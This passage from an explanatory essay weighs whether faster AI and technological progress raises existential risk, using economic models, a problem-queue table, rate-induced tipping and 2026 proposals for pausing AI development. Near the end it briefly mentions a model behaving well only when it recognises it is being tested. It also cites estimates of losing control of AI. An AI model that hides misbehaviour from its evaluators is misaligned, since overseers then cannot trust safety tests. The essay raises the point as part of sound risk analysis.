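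That result requires people to cut their consumption by about 55% for the whole ten years, and every sacrifice to protect against all the new technologies at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that the second condition is reasonable for some measures, such as testing sewage for new diseases, but not for safety equipment that every laboratory needs. So the model shows that a very determined society could make speed safe, but it is poor evidence that ours would.

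### How much risk the gains are worth

Even if faster progress is more dangerous, the benefits might justify some risk. Charles Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when it makes sense to continue rapid AI progress and when to stop. In the simplest case in the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly chance of human extinction. Using it for another year is worthwhile as long as

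value of a year of life / yearly consumption < growth rate / extinction risk

The right-hand side is 10. The left-hand side is about 6 in the United States today, where a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year. The left-hand side rises as people get richer, so at some point they should stop. If γ is 1, they should continue for 40 years, until consumption has risen 55-fold, and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not start at all. Jones made up the two yearly risk figures to illustrate the choice.

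Longer lives raise the acceptable extinction risk more than greater wealth does. With γ at 2, 10% growth alone justifies a one-time extinction risk of up to 4.9%, and even infinite consumption justifies only 7.1%. If AI also halved the death rate, the limit at 10% growth would rise to 29%.

Jones assumes that a world without advanced AI faces no existential risk, so stopping AI development is perfectly safe in that model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reject that assumption. Jones also treats extinction as a transition risk with ζ = 1, so the speed of a given amount of progress doesn't affect the total risk. Their conclusions differ mainly because they assume different dangers.

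Speed can matter even when the total risk is the same. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord asks what would happen if all progress came a year earlier. Suppose the quality of life is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in five successive years, after which humanity ends, for a total of 15. If an asteroid causes the end, the date stays the same, and the total rises to 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6, or 20. If a technology causes it, the end also comes a year earlier, and the total falls to 2 + 3 + 4 + 5, or 14, because the first year is skipped and no year is added.

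The same thing happens in the middle row of the first table. Both crossings carry a 39% risk, but if a catastrophe happens, it comes after about 23 years on average on the slow crossing and after fewer than five on the fast one. Survivors of the fast crossing also reach the benefits 40 years sooner. Ord argues that the value of progress depends on what eventually ends humanity, and that speeding up only the safer kinds of progress may be better than speeding up everything.

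### Problems that arrive faster than solutions

The strongest reason to think speed is harmful is that laws, institutions and safety research need time to develop. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) warns in *Existential risk and rapid technological change* that faster technological change makes it harder for those who govern risks to keep up.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, in 1987, thirteen years after Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that common refrigerants and spray-can gases could destroy ozone. If the damage had built up five times as fast, that delay would have done as much harm as 65 years at the actual rate. But governments signed only two years after scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, so their response time depended partly on how urgent the problem looked.

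A simple queue shows why this matters. Suppose progress creates 50 dangerous problems, one a year on the slow path, and governments can solve one a year. Each unsolved problem carries a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe. On the slow path, every problem stays open for a year, so the total risk is 39%. If progress is five times as fast, all 50 problems arrive within ten years.

| Problems governments solve each year | Years until they solve the last one | Total risk |
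|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Over 99.9% |
| 2 | 25 | 98% |
| 4 | 13 | 52% |
| 5 | 10 | 10% |

If governments keep their old pace, faster progress doesn't shorten the dangerous period, because the last problem stays unsolved until year 50. To hold the total at 39%, governments have to work about 4.3 times as fast. Real governments could do better by dealing with the worst problems first or covering several with one law, or do worse because one unsolved problem can make another harder to solve.

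Safety research can also reduce dangers before they arrive. Suppose it halves the risk of all remaining steps every 20 years, whatever the pace of progress. The transition risk in the fifty-year example is then 21% on the slow crossing and 34% on the fast one. If safety research also becomes five times as fast, the risk on the fast crossing falls to 21%, the same as on the slow one. If all the risk is state risk and the halving still takes 20 years, the fast crossing remains safer, with a risk of 8% compared with 21% on the slow one, provided the danger ends when the crossing does.

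### Changes that are safe only if they are slow

Some systems survive a slow change but fail if the same change happens fast. Peter Ashwin and colleagues described this as rate-induced tipping in *Tipping Points in Open Systems* (2012), which deals mainly with the climate. A simple equation shows how it works:

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ

Here x is the state of the system, λ is an outside condition, and μ is a positive constant. If λ stays fixed, x settles at a resting point of −λ − √μ, unless it starts above a threshold at −λ + √μ, in which case it grows without limit. Changing λ moves both points by the same amount, so a slow change in λ, however large, cannot push x over the threshold.

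However, the system takes time to follow its resting point, so if λ rises at a steady rate r, the system lags behind that point and is closer to the threshold. The lag settles at a constant size if r is below μ, but if r is above μ, it keeps growing until the system crosses the threshold. A total change in λ smaller than 2√μ is safe at any speed, because even a sudden jump of that size can't carry the system over the threshold.

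Peat soil may behave like this. Microbes release heat as they break down the soil, and warmth makes them work faster. The extra heat escapes if the climate warms slowly, but if it warms quickly enough, heat can build up faster than it escapes, and the soil temperature surges. Researchers call this the compost-bomb instability.

The queue has a similar critical rate, because the backlog keeps growing whenever problems arrive faster than governments can solve them. But nobody has measured such a rate for a government or an economy, and societies can change how they respond in ways that soil can't. Rate-induced tipping shows that a fast change can destroy a system that could survive the same change at a slower pace, but not that any likely pace of technological progress would do so.

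### AI on the side of defence

AI could also speed up the responses, which would reduce the mismatch in speed that worries MacAskill and Moorhouse. It could search for flaws in software, design vaccines, draft and compare laws, and do much of the research on its own safety.

AI seems likely to help most with analysis. It could shorten the drafting of a treaty much more than the time rival governments need to trust each other. Suppose a response now takes ten years, half for analysis and half for negotiation and enforcement. If AI made the analysis ten times as fast and changed nothing else, the response would still take five and a half years. Governments would be responding less than twice as fast, and in the queue they needed to be more than four times as fast.

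Safety research could speed up more, since much of it happens on computers. But the models best able to help with it may also be the most dangerous. Pausing later rather than earlier gives researchers more capable AI to work with, but the systems present during the pause are also more dangerous.

### The argument over pace in 2026

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in 2026 that slowing the growth of AI capabilities could give safety work another year or two. That work includes making models pursue the goals their developers intend, understanding what happens inside them, and testing them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes this proposal and one from the AI Futures Project, which suggests limiting the existential risk that each leading company creates to, for example, 1% a month.

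The economist Li Gan examines when such proposals would work. In his scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts at almost everything, and the chance of losing control of it is 75% if development goes at full speed. Both figures are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the same 75% and divides the hazard equally between state risk and transition risk.

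On those figures, slowing down without doing extra safety work would make things worse. If the same progress took twice as long, the state risk would double and the total would rise from 75% to about 88%. Slowing down helps only if people use the extra time to reduce the risk. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been. A year of research before the 18 months begin would therefore lower the total from 75% to about 39%, not counting the danger during that year. If the research were half as productive, the total would be about 56%.

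Gan adds a time limit, because a rival could overtake a company or country that slowed down. The AI Futures Project estimates that the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so development can take at most 30 months (18 plus 12). To keep the risk under a limit close to 1% a month, safety research has to make the final model 57 times less dangerous. At the research productivity Gan assumes, this takes at least 17 months even if all computing power goes to safety. If productivity is less than about 57% of what Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

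One policy that could meet both is to do safety research first, then develop AI at the original pace. Computing power keeps growing during the delay, so a lab that starts a year late can follow the original path with a quarter of the share of its computers it would have needed without the delay. It can use the rest for more safety research. In Gan's scenario, this leaves an 8% risk even when research is only just productive enough, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

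Those who reject slowing down often rely on Trammell and Aschenbrenner. 2PM's *On "Existential Risk and Growth"* (2026) argues that nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and climate change already make waiting dangerous, and that risk "is outrun". Faster, please!'s *AI acceleration* suggests that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". Both go further than Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who studied faster growth across all technologies, not faster AI alone, and who say their result is no argument against regulating risky technologies. In their model, strict regulation is one of the main ways growth lowers risk.

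Existing dangers are also a weak reason to reject a short pause. If the risk from everything except AI is 0.1% a year, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, a one-year delay adds about 0.1 percentage points of risk. A delay that lowered the risk from AI from 10% to 9.8% would more than make up for that. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom also considered state risk before advanced AI low compared with the transition risk from AI.

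Delay does more harm to people alive today. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, and advanced AI might save some of them. For someone who counts only the present generation and expects AI to prevent nearly all deaths, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk by at least 0.75 percentage points. Pausing after AI becomes very capable could do far more harm, since state risk in the *Agreements Have a Clock* scenario averages nearly 4% a month over the 18 months.

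### Which facts would decide it

Supporters of a slower pace must believe that safety research reduces risk quickly enough to outweigh the danger of waiting, and that rivals won't use the delay to overtake them. Opponents must believe that waiting is dangerous in itself, that defences will speed up along with AI, or that a slowdown would let someone less careful take the lead. Each of these beliefs could be wrong, and some can be tested before any catastrophe.

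The productivity of safety research matters most, and Gan points out that nobody has measured how much risk the research removes. Companies could give research teams different amounts of time to make copies of the same model safer, then have outsiders test how often each copy still causes serious harm. A year's delay would look valuable if an extra six months halved the failure rate on tests the teams had never seen, but most of the case for a pause would disappear if the rate barely changed. The tests would need to be hard for a model to recognise, since a model that behaved well only when tested would make the research look more productive than it was.

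Records of smaller accidents could help separate state risk from transition risk. If serious incidents happen at a steady rate for as long as a model is in use, the risk comes mainly from the passage of time, but if they cluster around the training and release of new models, it comes mainly from each new step. Comparing periods of fast and slow releases could then give a rough estimate of ζ. For example, if a company doubles its pace of improvement and incidents per month also double, the risk per step hasn't changed. If incidents quadruple, the faster pace has doubled the risk per step.

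Response times are easier to observe. Security teams can compare how long attackers take to exploit a new software flaw with how long most users take to install the fix. Governments could record the time from the first credible warning about a new technology to an enforced rule. If AI shortens these delays as much as it shortens the time between dangerous advances, the queue of unsolved problems stays manageable. But if only the dangerous advances speed up, even a very short burst of progress could leave decades' worth of unsolved problems.
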